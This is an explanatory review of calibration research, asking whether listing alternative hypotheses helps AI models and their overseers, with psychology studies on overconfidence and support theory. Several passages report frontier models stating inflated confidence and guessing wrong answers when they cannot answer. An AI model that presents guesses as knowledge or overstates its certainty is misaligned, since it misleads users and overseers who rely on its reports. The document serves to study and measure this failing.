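# Does listing several hypotheses make AI systems and their overseers better calibrated?

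## What calibration is and what a list of hypotheses could change

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a doctor diagnosing a disease, or to a language model that puts a percentage beside its answer. Both are often overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their stated confidence implies. A common remedy is hypothesis elicitation, which means getting a person or model to state several competing answers before, or instead of, committing to one.

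Suppose a doctor examines a patient with a painful, swollen calf and is 90% sure it is a muscle strain. A colleague asks, "What else could it be?", and the doctor adds a blood clot and a skin infection. The question has probably had some effect, but it is not obvious which. The doctor may order a scan and find a clot, drop from 90% to 70% and send the patient home anyway, or spend the afternoon ruling out an infection in someone with a strained muscle. A language model that has given one answer at 90% can be asked the same question, and the outcomes vary just as much, except that somebody else usually has to read the list.

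### A hundred answers at 90%

If 100 answers each have a stated confidence of 90% and only 70 are right, their source is overconfident by 20 points. Relabeling all 100 answers as 70% would make the calibration perfect, but the same 30 answers would still be wrong, and the labels wouldn't show which ones. A person with time to check 40 answers could only pick them at random, and would find about 12 of the errors with either set of labels.

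The relabelling does not provide discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. When every answer has the same confidence label, every comparison is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 before and after the relabelling.

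Two other scores appear throughout the research, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The hundred answers here all fall in one band, so the ECE is that band's gap, 0.20. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.1², or 0.01, and a wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The average over the hundred answers is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

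The last row of the table gives an example of a useful change. The same 70 answers are right, but confidence has fallen on a group of 40 that includes most of the wrong answers and has stayed at 90% on the rest.

| Labels on the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | about 12 |
| All at 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | about 12 |
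| 60 at 90% (54 right), 40 at 40% (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 24, if the checker starts with the low ones |

ECE is the same for the last two rows, while the Brier score differs. But the Brier score also improves from 0.25 to 0.21 when every confidence is cut by the same amount, so a better Brier score alone doesn't show that mistakes are easier to find. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated the flat-label case with 100,000 questions. A rule that gave every answer a confidence of 50%, the average accuracy, had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50.

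A model can also be terribly calibrated yet have some discrimination. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, choosing only those where it put its own chance of success at 50% or more, and state that chance for each one. They set aside 13 that were already solved or badly posed. The average forecast on the other 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. Its ECE was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% on every problem.

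A flat forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09, but it would not have helped anyone decide which problems to try first. The model's own forecasts helped somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.714. Four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more were solved, compared with five of the other 70. These counts are small, and some of the problems shared a proof strategy. The model also picked the problems itself, so nothing is known about its forecasts below 50%. Predicting success on future work is also a different task from judging an answer already given. Still, the model's forecasts, though badly inflated, would be more useful to a mathematician with a limited budget than a calibrated 10% on every problem.

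### How far current models miss

For answers already given, the gap between confidence and accuracy can be smaller and the discrimination worse. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. On the clean version of the test, the 123 answers in that band had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. With the evidence buried, the figures were 98.4% and 81%. The model gave nearly every answer the same high confidence, and it was too high, which is close to the first row of the table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and was close to calibrated on the clean version, though mildly overconfident on the buried one.

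Models differ a good deal in calibration, and not all of them are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models, all since overtaken by newer releases, and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

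Claude Opus 4.6 reached that result while being underconfident on all four types of question in the test. If asking for alternatives lowered confidence by 20 points on every answer, it would correct the calibration of the source in the worked example but make a model like this one even more underconfident.

A related failing is guessing at factual questions the model cannot answer. This is easier to track in the newest models because the test does not require them to state a probability. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of such cases and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 55%, both at maximum effort. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.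 Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon (58% against 48%) but also guessed more often when it could not answer.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from an earlier set of questions, so they can't be compared directly with the 59%.

The firm's page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. So when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and declined or gave a partial answer the rest of the time. The 59% is not the share of all its responses that were wrong.

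Guessing is related to overconfidence because an answer given without a confidence level looks like knowledge to a reader. But the guessing rate does not measure calibration, because its formula leaves out stated confidence. A model could answer every question, mark each wild guess "10%", and be right on a tenth of those guesses. It would have a guessing rate of 100% and perfect calibration. Another model could decline 45 of 100 questions and answer the other 55 at 99% confidence, getting 50 right. Its guessing rate would be only 10%, since five of its 50 failures were wrong answers and the other 45 were declined questions. It would still be overconfident, because only 91% of its answers were right. The Artificial Analysis figures show that leading models still often answer when they should not, but not how confident those models would have claimed to be.

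### What a list can change

Asking for alternatives could affect this problem in several ways, and in a trial, a drop in confidence alone does not show which occurred.

A list can add information. If the doctor had not thought of a clot, seeing it on the list makes it possible to order a scan. Coverage is how often a list of candidate answers contains a correct one. Suppose each of the 100 answers in the worked example becomes a list. The leading hypothesis, the answer currently thought most likely, is right in 70 cases, and the right answer appears somewhere on 90 of the lists. Twenty errors are now recoverable in principle, but recovering them depends on knowing when to leave the leading hypothesis. A reader who abandons it in 30 cases at random will give up about 21 right answers and have the chance to correct about six wrong ones. Even if that reader then picks the right answer whenever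 it is on the rest of the list, the total falls from 70 right to about 55.

A list can also move probability between answers, as when the doctor goes from 90% on a strain to 70%, with 20% on a clot and 10% on an infection. If the leading hypothesis loses the same 20 points in every case, this is the same flat relabelling as before. Discrimination improves only if the leading hypothesis tends to lose more when it is wrong, which is the main thing to look for in any experiment on alternatives.

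This requirement is harder to meet for a list, because a list contains several answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues' simulation included a rule that set confidence by the difficulty of the question, regardless of the answer. It did well on the standard scores, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but it gave all ten answers to any one question the same confidence, so it couldn't help anyone choose among them. They also tested ten real methods of estimating confidence on 11 language models, and most of these also did poorly at distinguishing answers that differed in meaning. A confidence score that identifies risky questions well may therefore fail to rank the answers on a list.

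Finally, a list redirects attention, and it can do so without changing anyone's probabilities. The doctor may remain 90% sure and still order the scan, because a missed clot is dangerous and a scan is cheap. But a list can also spread attention too thinly. Five hypotheses for each of 100 answers make 500 items, and a person who could have checked 40 answers properly may instead skim many implausible possibilities.

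### Who writes the list and who reads it

A list of hypotheses can come from the person or model making the judgement, or from someone else. A doctor can write a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, or receive one from a colleague or a computer. Intelligence analysts who use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses must list the rival explanations before they score the evidence against each one. A researcher can ask a language model for several answers in one reply or collect them from separate calls.

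Someone who generates their own list may think of a possibility they had neglected, but they cannot list one they have never heard of. A list supplied by someone else can include such possibilities, but it can also include the supplier's mistakes, and a reader may take an item more seriously than it deserves merely because it is on the list.

There is direct evidence that language models' confidence in an answer depends on its apparent source. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with one of the options as the answer. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of about 16 points when the researchers read confidence from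 the probability the model gave to the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Calibration was better, on average, when the answer was in the user's message.

The size of the effect varied widely. With stated percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and under two points for the larger Llama 3.1. The experiment used single answers, so it doesn't show whether a model would treat a whole list of its own hypotheses more generously than a list from outside. Still, it gives a reason not to average results from the two kinds of list together.

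When a model generates a list of hypotheses and supplies it to its overseer, the person who checks its answers or conduct, the list could help either one without helping the other. If the model in the worked example learns to say 70% instead of 90%, its calibration error disappears, but an overseer who accepts every answer above 60% still lets through the same 30 errors. Overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, is unchanged. Conversely, the model might keep claiming 90% for its leading hypothesis but list a good alternative below it. Its calibration would be as bad as before, but a careful reader might catch more mistakes.

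The confidence a reader perceives can also differ from the confidence inside the model. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several signals of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, and the numbers they stated when asked were the worst. The researchers also asked native speakers how sure an AI system seemed when it used various hedging phrases. For English phrases, the readers' ranges were on average 23 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain phrases than English speakers did. A model could therefore attach a well-chosen hedge to each hypothesis on a list and still leave its overseer with probabilities that differ from its own.

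## How thinking of alternatives changes a person's confidence

A doctor who is 90% sure that a swollen calf is a muscle strain can usually say why. Perhaps the patient went running yesterday and the pain gets worse on stretching. Those reasons came to mind because the doctor was already thinking of a strain, and the doctor may not have looked for reasons to suspect a clot. The 90% then reflects how strong the case for a strain seems on its own. If this kind of one-sided search causes overconfidence, asking for alternatives should reduce it by making people look for reasons to believe other explanations too.

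### Reasons for and reasons against

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this idea with two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered ten questions by choosing an answer and giving a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. They then got ten more questions of similar difficulty, but before choosing, they had to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rate the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. This took about three minutes a question.

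Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and the share of right answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from better answers. The fall in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy could have been chance. The Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209, and the researchers called the calibration one of the best they had observed.

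The second experiment tested reasons for and against an answer separately. Another 200 volunteers answered 30 questions in the ordinary way and 30 with reasons. This time, when giving reasons, they chose an answer first, wrote only one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. One group wrote the best reason for their choice, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

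Writing a supporting reason barely reduced overconfidence, from 9.8 points to 9.4, as one would expect if people think of supporting reasons anyway. Writing a contrary reason reduced it from 7.4 points to 5.2, which was not a significant drop. Calibration was also scored as the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. This score improved significantly in the group that wrote a contrary reason, from 0.015 to 0.009. In the group that wrote both kinds of reason, it went from 0.012 to 0.006, which was not significant.

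The score improved by the same amount in those last two groups, so the contrast between them is weaker than it looks. Koriat and colleagues concluded that writing both kinds of reason did not work, and noted that the contrary reasons were often just qualifications of the supporting ones. They may be right. Calibration also failed to improve in another group of 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing. But the experiment is better evidence that supporting reasons don't help than that a contrary reason helps only when written alone.

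People also found it hard to produce contrary reasons. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people they had asked for contrary reasons, because those 11 had written only or mostly supporting ones.

In the first experiment, people wrote an average of 18.3 reasons for an answer and 13.4 against one. Their confidence correlated with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (0.66) and the first reason against the rejected answer (0.39). It had almost no correlation with the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer (0.00) or the first reason against the chosen answer (−0.02), even though people had written down and rated these reasons before stating their confidence.

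Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write contrary reasons improved calibration by making people less confident in general, while people still used the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be most sure of. That would be little more than relabelling every answer from 90% to 70%. Resolution, a component of the Brier score related to discrimination, is higher when accuracy differs more between levels of confidence. It doubled in the first experiment, from 0.009 to 0.018, but this too could have been chance.

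### Attempts to repeat the result

Later researchers had trouble getting the same result. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, cite as examples a 1982 study of forecasts by Fischhoff and MacGregor and a 1992 study by Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka. The 1982 failure is the more awkward because Fischhoff was also an author of the original study. Participants in the 1982 study predicted events in the coming month, such as elections and sports results, and said how sure they were. The switch from trivia questions to forecasts probably doesn't explain the failure. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a project that Fischhoff and Lichtenstein carried out for the US Navy, describes almost no difference between confidence in these forecasts and confidence in general knowledge.

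The same report describes another failure, a 1983 study by Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein in which participants answered ten questions, then listed supporting and contradicting reasons for ten new ones. Their calibration did not improve. The task most resembled that of the group in the 1980 study that wrote both kinds of reason, so the result is not direct evidence against writing contrary reasons alone. However, people in the 1983 study who saw a question with two possible answers were better calibrated and less overconfident than people who saw only one answer and judged whether it was true.

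In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) suggest another explanation for the successes. People do not normally list reasons against their own answers, so asking them to do so may simply hint that they should lower their confidence. The researchers looked for a method that gave no such hint. In their first experiment, 175 people sorted 50 questions into three to six piles by how sure they were of their answers, then gave each pile a probability. They were still overconfident by 11 to 14 percentage points. People limited to three piles claimed certainty about half as often as an earlier group that had no piles, but about 20% of their "certain" answers were wrong, a similar share to the earlier group's.

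A hint can also make people underconfident. Perceptronics had eight academic experts on confidence answer 500 general-knowledge questions. They all knew that people tend to be overconfident, and as a group they were underconfident.

Some psychologists doubt that one-sided search causes overconfidence. Suppose someone has an accurate sense of how likely each answer is to be right but reports it with random error. The answers they mark 100% will include many that the error pushed upward, so fewer than 100% of them will be right. The person will look overconfident at the top of the scale even if their search for evidence was unbiased. Unusually tricky questions can also produce overconfidence.

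Sieck and colleagues tried to test for a one-sided search more directly. In their account, a person who sees two options finds one more familiar and searches memory for an explanation of why it is true. If the explanation is acceptable, the person gives the other option little thought. So after people had chosen an answer, the researchers showed them each option separately and asked how likely it was to be true, as if they had never seen the other. Confidence and overconfidence both fell in two experiments. Random error in reporting would not by itself produce this drop, so some of the overconfidence probably comes from fixing on one option. But judging each option separately takes more effort than writing down an objection to the favorite.

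### Whether the alternative has to be the opposite

When a question has only two possible answers, considering an alternative means considering the opposite. Most real problems have more possibilities, and Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether considering any alternative would reduce bias. They used a known effect called explanation bias, in which people who explain how something might happen come to think it more likely.

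In the first study, students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. All but a control group then explained why risk-taking might go with success, with failure, or with neither. Everyone estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success afterwards. Those who explained only a positive relationship gave an average estimate of 0.65, those who explained only a negative one gave −0.17, and the control group gave 0.32. Students who explained any two of the three relationships gave averages between 0.26 and 0.33.

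Having to explain a second possibility seems to have made these students think of others on their own. When asked to justify their estimates, they were as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had. They were not simply averaging the two relationships they had explained, since those who explained "negative" and "none" did not give lower estimates than those who explained "positive" and "none". Nor had they become confused, since they were as confident in their estimates as everyone else.

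In a second study, with 548 students and a fictional football match, some students explained a convincing win for one team and then a narrow win for the same team. For the team called Medway, explaining both wins made students lean significantly less toward a Medway win than explaining only the convincing one did, even though the facts they recalled still favored Medway. The alternative therefore did not have to favor the other team to have an effect. In a third study, the effect depended on how plausible people found the alternative, so a list padded with far-fetched possibilities may do little for the person who writes it.

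These studies provide only limited evidence about calibration. Explaining a second possible relationship brought estimates back to the level of the control group, whose members mentioned about as many possible relationships as the students who had explained two. The second explanation therefore removed a bias that the first had created, but there is no sign that it made judgments better than the control group's. Estimates also returned to about 0.3 rather than zero, even though the firefighters' case histories contained no relationship between risk-taking and success. The students may have been using sensible ideas about firefighting, but the study has no correct answer to check their estimates against.

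### When alternatives are hard to think of

Asking people for many alternatives can increase bias, even if asking for one helps. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after learning an outcome that it was predictable all along. They asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Listing ten was hard, and the people who tried it showed more hindsight bias.

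Listing many alternatives can make an outcome seem more inevitable, because people pay attention to how hard it feels to think of alternatives as well as to the ones they come up with. Someone who struggles to find a sixth may conclude that there aren't many, and that the actual outcome was more or less bound to happen.

Koriat and colleagues' volunteers probably avoided this trap, because they gave only about three reasons per question on average, even though they were urged to give reasons for and against each answer. A form that requires five hypotheses could cause the problem for somebody who can think of only two. This is a reason not to set a high quota, but hindsight bias differs from confidence in an answer that nobody has checked yet, and comparing two with ten doesn't show where the harm begins or what number is right.

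### Better calibration or a general drop in confidence

The main worry about all these exercises is that they make people less sure of everything, including what they have right. *Known Unknowns*, by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, addressed this by comparing two prompts. One asked people for two reasons why an option they had rejected might be correct. The other asked for two pieces of missing information that would help them decide. If the question was which of four cars has the largest engine, a person might answer the second prompt with "I don't know what a CX-5 is."

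Their second study gave 254 students eight four-option questions, with separate groups for the two prompts and for no prompt. Their third gave 250 adults ten two-option questions without a prompt and ten with one. The table compares the results with those of Koriat and colleagues. All figures are percentage-point changes from having no prompt.

| Study | What people wrote | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
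|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat and colleagues, experiment 1 | All reasons for and against both answers | −2.3 | +4.0 | −6.3 |
| Koriat and colleagues, experiment 2 | One reason for the chosen answer | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Koriat and colleagues, experiment 2 | One reason against it | −0.9 | +1.5 | −2.2 |
| Koriat and colleagues, experiment 2 | One of each | −0.9 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Walters and colleagues, study 2 | Reasons for a rejected option | +0.3 | +6.6 | −6.3 |
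| Walters and colleagues, study 2 | Missing information | −4.3 | +3.7 | −8.0 |
| Walters and colleagues, study 3 | Reasons for a rejected option | −2.0 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Walters and colleagues, study 3 | Missing information | −5.0 | −0.3 | −4.7 |

Thinking about alternatives barely changed confidence in any of these experiments, with the largest drop being 2.3 points. Where it reduced overconfidence by more than two points, the reduction came mostly from people answering more questions correctly, presumably because some saw a better case for the other option and switched. Improving accuracy is the most useful effect of considering an alternative, but it doesn't happen reliably. Accuracy rose by a significant 6.6 points in Walters and colleagues' second study but did not improve in their third.

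Prompting people to think about missing information, by contrast, lowered their confidence by four or five points and had no significant effect on accuracy, which makes it look more like a general drop in confidence. To test this, Walters and colleagues grouped the questions in their third study by topic. On four topics, including the calories in food, people were normally overconfident, and the prompt reduced their overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the other five, such as life expectancy by country, people were normally well calibrated or slightly underconfident, and the prompt made little difference, increasing underconfidence from 2.6 points to 3.9. Considering alternatives had no significant effect in either group of topics.

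This is the best evidence in these experiments that a prompt can lower confidence selectively, but the difference between the two groups of subjects fell just short of statistical significance. A person with limited time to check also needs confidence to fall on the wrong answers, and lowering it in the right subjects doesn't guarantee that.

On that second point, the researchers' first study is discouraging. In it, 134 students listed reasons for their confidence on three questions and later rated, on a seven-point scale, how far each reason concerned something unknown. On questions where a student's reasons scored one point higher, confidence was 3.7 points lower but accuracy was 3.3 points higher, which is the opposite of good discrimination. The researchers had not predicted this, and with only three questions per student, it may not hold up.

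The third study is also relevant to the argument about tricky questions, because it drew its questions at random from a pool of more than 778,000. Without a prompt, people were overconfident by only about five points, compared with 23.5 in the second study. The two studies also differed in format and participants, so question selection may not explain the whole gap. But a remedy that appears to work well on hard, hand-picked questions may have much less overconfidence to correct on ordinary ones.

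### Spreading probability over every outcome

When the answer is a number, such as the length of the Nile, a person has no obvious second option to consider. Researchers often ask instead for a range that the person is 90% sure contains the answer. Moore and Healy report that these ranges contain the correct answer less than half the time.

*A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) proposes dividing all the possible values into intervals and asking people to give each interval a probability, totaling 100%. This should make people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore. The 90% ranges calculated from each person's probabilities were wider than the ranges other people gave directly, and they contained the right answer more often.

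Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, saw a problem with that comparison. Suppose a fan is certain that a football team will score between 19 and 24 points, and has to fill in eight boxes covering every possible score. An empty box may look like a mistake, so the fan puts 2% in each of the other seven. Only 86% is left for the favored box, and a 90% range now has to extend beyond it. The range is wider, but the fan is as certain as ever. (Dividing a possibility into parts can also raise its total probability, which is the unpacking effect.)

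Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence in the same way for everyone. Participants made a best guess about, for example, an upcoming football game. Some then gave a probability for each interval of possible outcomes. All participants rated their confidence in the guess and how likely it was to be right or close, and one study also offered them a bet on it. The researchers expected to confirm the earlier finding, but in ten preregistered studies, assigning probabilities usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. Three of the studies tried changes meant to lower confidence, which either failed or raised it instead.

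One test in the earlier work avoided this problem. People gave wider ranges on new questions after practicing with intervals on earlier ones. Hu and Simmons ran what they considered a cleaner version and could not reproduce the result. They also found that the width of a person's range was barely correlated with their willingness to bet on their guess (−0.05 for ranges given directly and −0.11 for ranges calculated from the intervals). Confidence ratings had a stronger correlation with willingness to bet, at 0.28. The evidence that this method reduces overconfidence is weak because the positive results rest on a measure that the task itself can inflate and that poorly predicts how people would act.

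Hu and Simmons' last two studies suggest that dividing probability among possible answers reinforces what people already believe. Someone who puts most of the probability around their best guess has in effect restated that guess in more detail. People can assign a number to an alternative without thinking about why it might be true, which may be why this does less to reduce overconfidence than writing a reason.

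### Averaging two guesses from one person

When the answer is a number, a person can also average the alternative with their first guess. This improves the estimate rather than the confidence level, and it doesn't work for diagnoses such as a strain or a clot, which can't be averaged.

In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging in a second guess made straight away helped about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess, and a second guess made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

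The delay matters because averaging helps only when the two errors differ. Suppose the true value is 50. Guesses of 40 and 56 average 48, which is closer than either guess. Guesses of 40 and 44 average 42, which is closer than the first guess but not the second. If both guesses are 40, averaging them changes nothing.

If two guesses have errors e₁ and e₂, the squared error of their average is (e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂)/4. If each guess has a mean squared error of V over many questions, their average has a mean squared error of V(1 + r)/2, where r measures how closely the errors match, including any bias they share. When r is 1, the errors are identical and averaging doesn't help. When r is 0.8, averaging reduces the squared error by 10%, and when r is 0, by half. After three weeks people have presumably forgotten some of what led them to their first guess, so r is lower.

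In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to make people's second guesses err differently from their first without a delay between the two. They asked people to estimate the dates of historical events. They then told some of them to assume that the first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, work out whether it was likely to be too high or too low, and guess again. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy more for these people than for those who simply guessed a second time, though averaging with another person's guess helped even more. Averaging can help even if the second guess is less accurate than the first. If their errors are unrelated, the average beats the first guess alone as long as the second guess's average squared error is less than three times the first's.

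## How dividing a question into more possibilities moves probability

Suppose a colleague gives the doctor with the swollen-calf patient a form with two boxes, "muscle strain" and "something else". A longer form might list "muscle strain", "blood clot", "skin infection" and "something else". Neither form adds information about the patient, and the doctor already knows that clots and infections exist, so the probability of a strain should be the same on both. In practice, people tend to give the strain a lower probability on the longer form, even if they haven't thought of a new reason or made a second guess.

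### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

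P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose "muscle strain" has a support of 9 and "something else" has a support of 1. The doctor's probability for a strain is 9/10, or 90%. Now replace "something else" with "a blood clot, a skin infection or something else". The longer phrase covers the same conditions, but the doctor is now thinking about clots and recalls that they also make a calf swell. If the support for the phrase rises from 1 to 3, the probability of a strain falls to 9/12, or 75%.

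This is an example of the unpacking effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) suggest two causes in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. Naming a possibility can remind people of something they had overlooked, or make one they had already considered more prominent.

Unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, whether it is the favorite or a rival. If the form had listed "a strained muscle, a torn muscle or a cramp" against "something else", the muscular explanation would have received a higher probability. Asking for alternatives lowers confidence in the leading hypothesis partly because it divides only the rivals into specific possibilities.

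It also matters whether people judge the parts together or one at a time. In the 1994 theory, the support for a phrase that names several parts is the sum of the support for each part. Rottenstreich and Tversky revised this in 1997 to allow the phrase as a whole to have less:

s(something else) ≤ s(clot, infection or other) ≤ s(clot) + s(infection) + s(other)

If the three parts have supports of 2, 1 and 1 when the doctor considers them separately, the phrase can have any support from 1 to 4, and the probability of a strain falls from 90% to 69% as that support rises. Asking for a separate number for each alternative should therefore move probability at least as much as mentioning them in passing.

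### Doctors and the diagnoses nobody named

Redelmeier and colleagues tested the effect on 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford. All read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others gave probabilities for the same three plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told everyone that the patient had only one condition, so the probabilities should add up to 100%.

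Doctors who saw the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. With the long list, the conditions covered by that option received a total of 69%, and the probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors with the short list had presumably all heard of appendicitis, a common cause of pain in that spot, but either they gave it too little probability or the doctors with the long list gave it too much. The case had no confirmed diagnosis, so the experiment can't show which list produced better calibrated probabilities.

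A second experiment ruled out forgetfulness as the only cause. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of just one outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the averages should total 100%, but they total 164%. Physicians already know that a patient might live for five years, so the excess probably came from their attention to the outcome they were asked about. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in published studies.

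The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students who read the same case, half estimated the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay and half his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. Support theory predicts this, because the shares of A and B in the formula always add up to 1. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some two-way judgments that added up to more than 1 and others that added up to less.

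Redelmeier and colleagues also found that unpacking can change what people do. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus who was taking steroids and had a fever and a headache. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a version that also named four more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. In the first group, 20% chose a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% in the second. The patient was fictional, so the additional scans could be good caution or waste.

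The researchers recommend that doctors unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, which they suggest may reduce overconfidence. They found that unpacking reduces confidence in the diagnoses already named. Whether that is an improvement depends on how overconfident the doctors already were.

### Missing branches

No list of diagnoses is complete, so many end with an entry such as "none of the above". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people treat that entry when the rest of the list has gaps. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Their versions sorted the reasons a car fails to start into four to eight branches, including "all other problems".

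Removing the branch for battery faults from the tree doesn't make those faults less likely, so their probability should move to "all other problems". But people were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out. They also thought a branch was more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, so the number of branches seems to matter more than the detail in each. Support theory predicts that extra detail on a single branch will raise the probability people give it, but not by how much.

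Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three possible reasons for the shortfall in "all other problems". People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. The researchers had people come up with causes and sort them into branches as separate tasks, and varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to people's estimates, and that uncertainty about the branches could add to it.

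People who read a list that somebody else wrote underestimate the possibilities grouped under "something else." A doctor who receives "strain, infection, something else" will probably assign a clot a lower probability than if the list had named it, even though "something else" makes the list logically complete.

### The pull toward equal shares

Support theory allows the content of each possibility to affect its judged probability, but the number of possibilities also has an effect. Someone who knows nothing about a question may divide the probability equally among the possibilities. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) found that a question's wording affects how many possibilities people start from. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and pulls answers toward 1/2. "Will the hottest day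 of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven, and pulls them toward 1/7.

Across three questions of this kind, 49% of answers to the second wording matched the equal share, compared with 19% of answers to the first. Moving toward the equal share can also raise a probability. When people estimated the chance that the warmest day would be a weekday, their average was 0.72 with the wording that brought seven days to mind, close to 5/7, and 0.61 with the yes-or-no wording. The effect remained when people had some relevant information. People read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and learned that the company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants. Their median estimate of this applicant's chances was 0.40 with one wording and 0.23 with the other.

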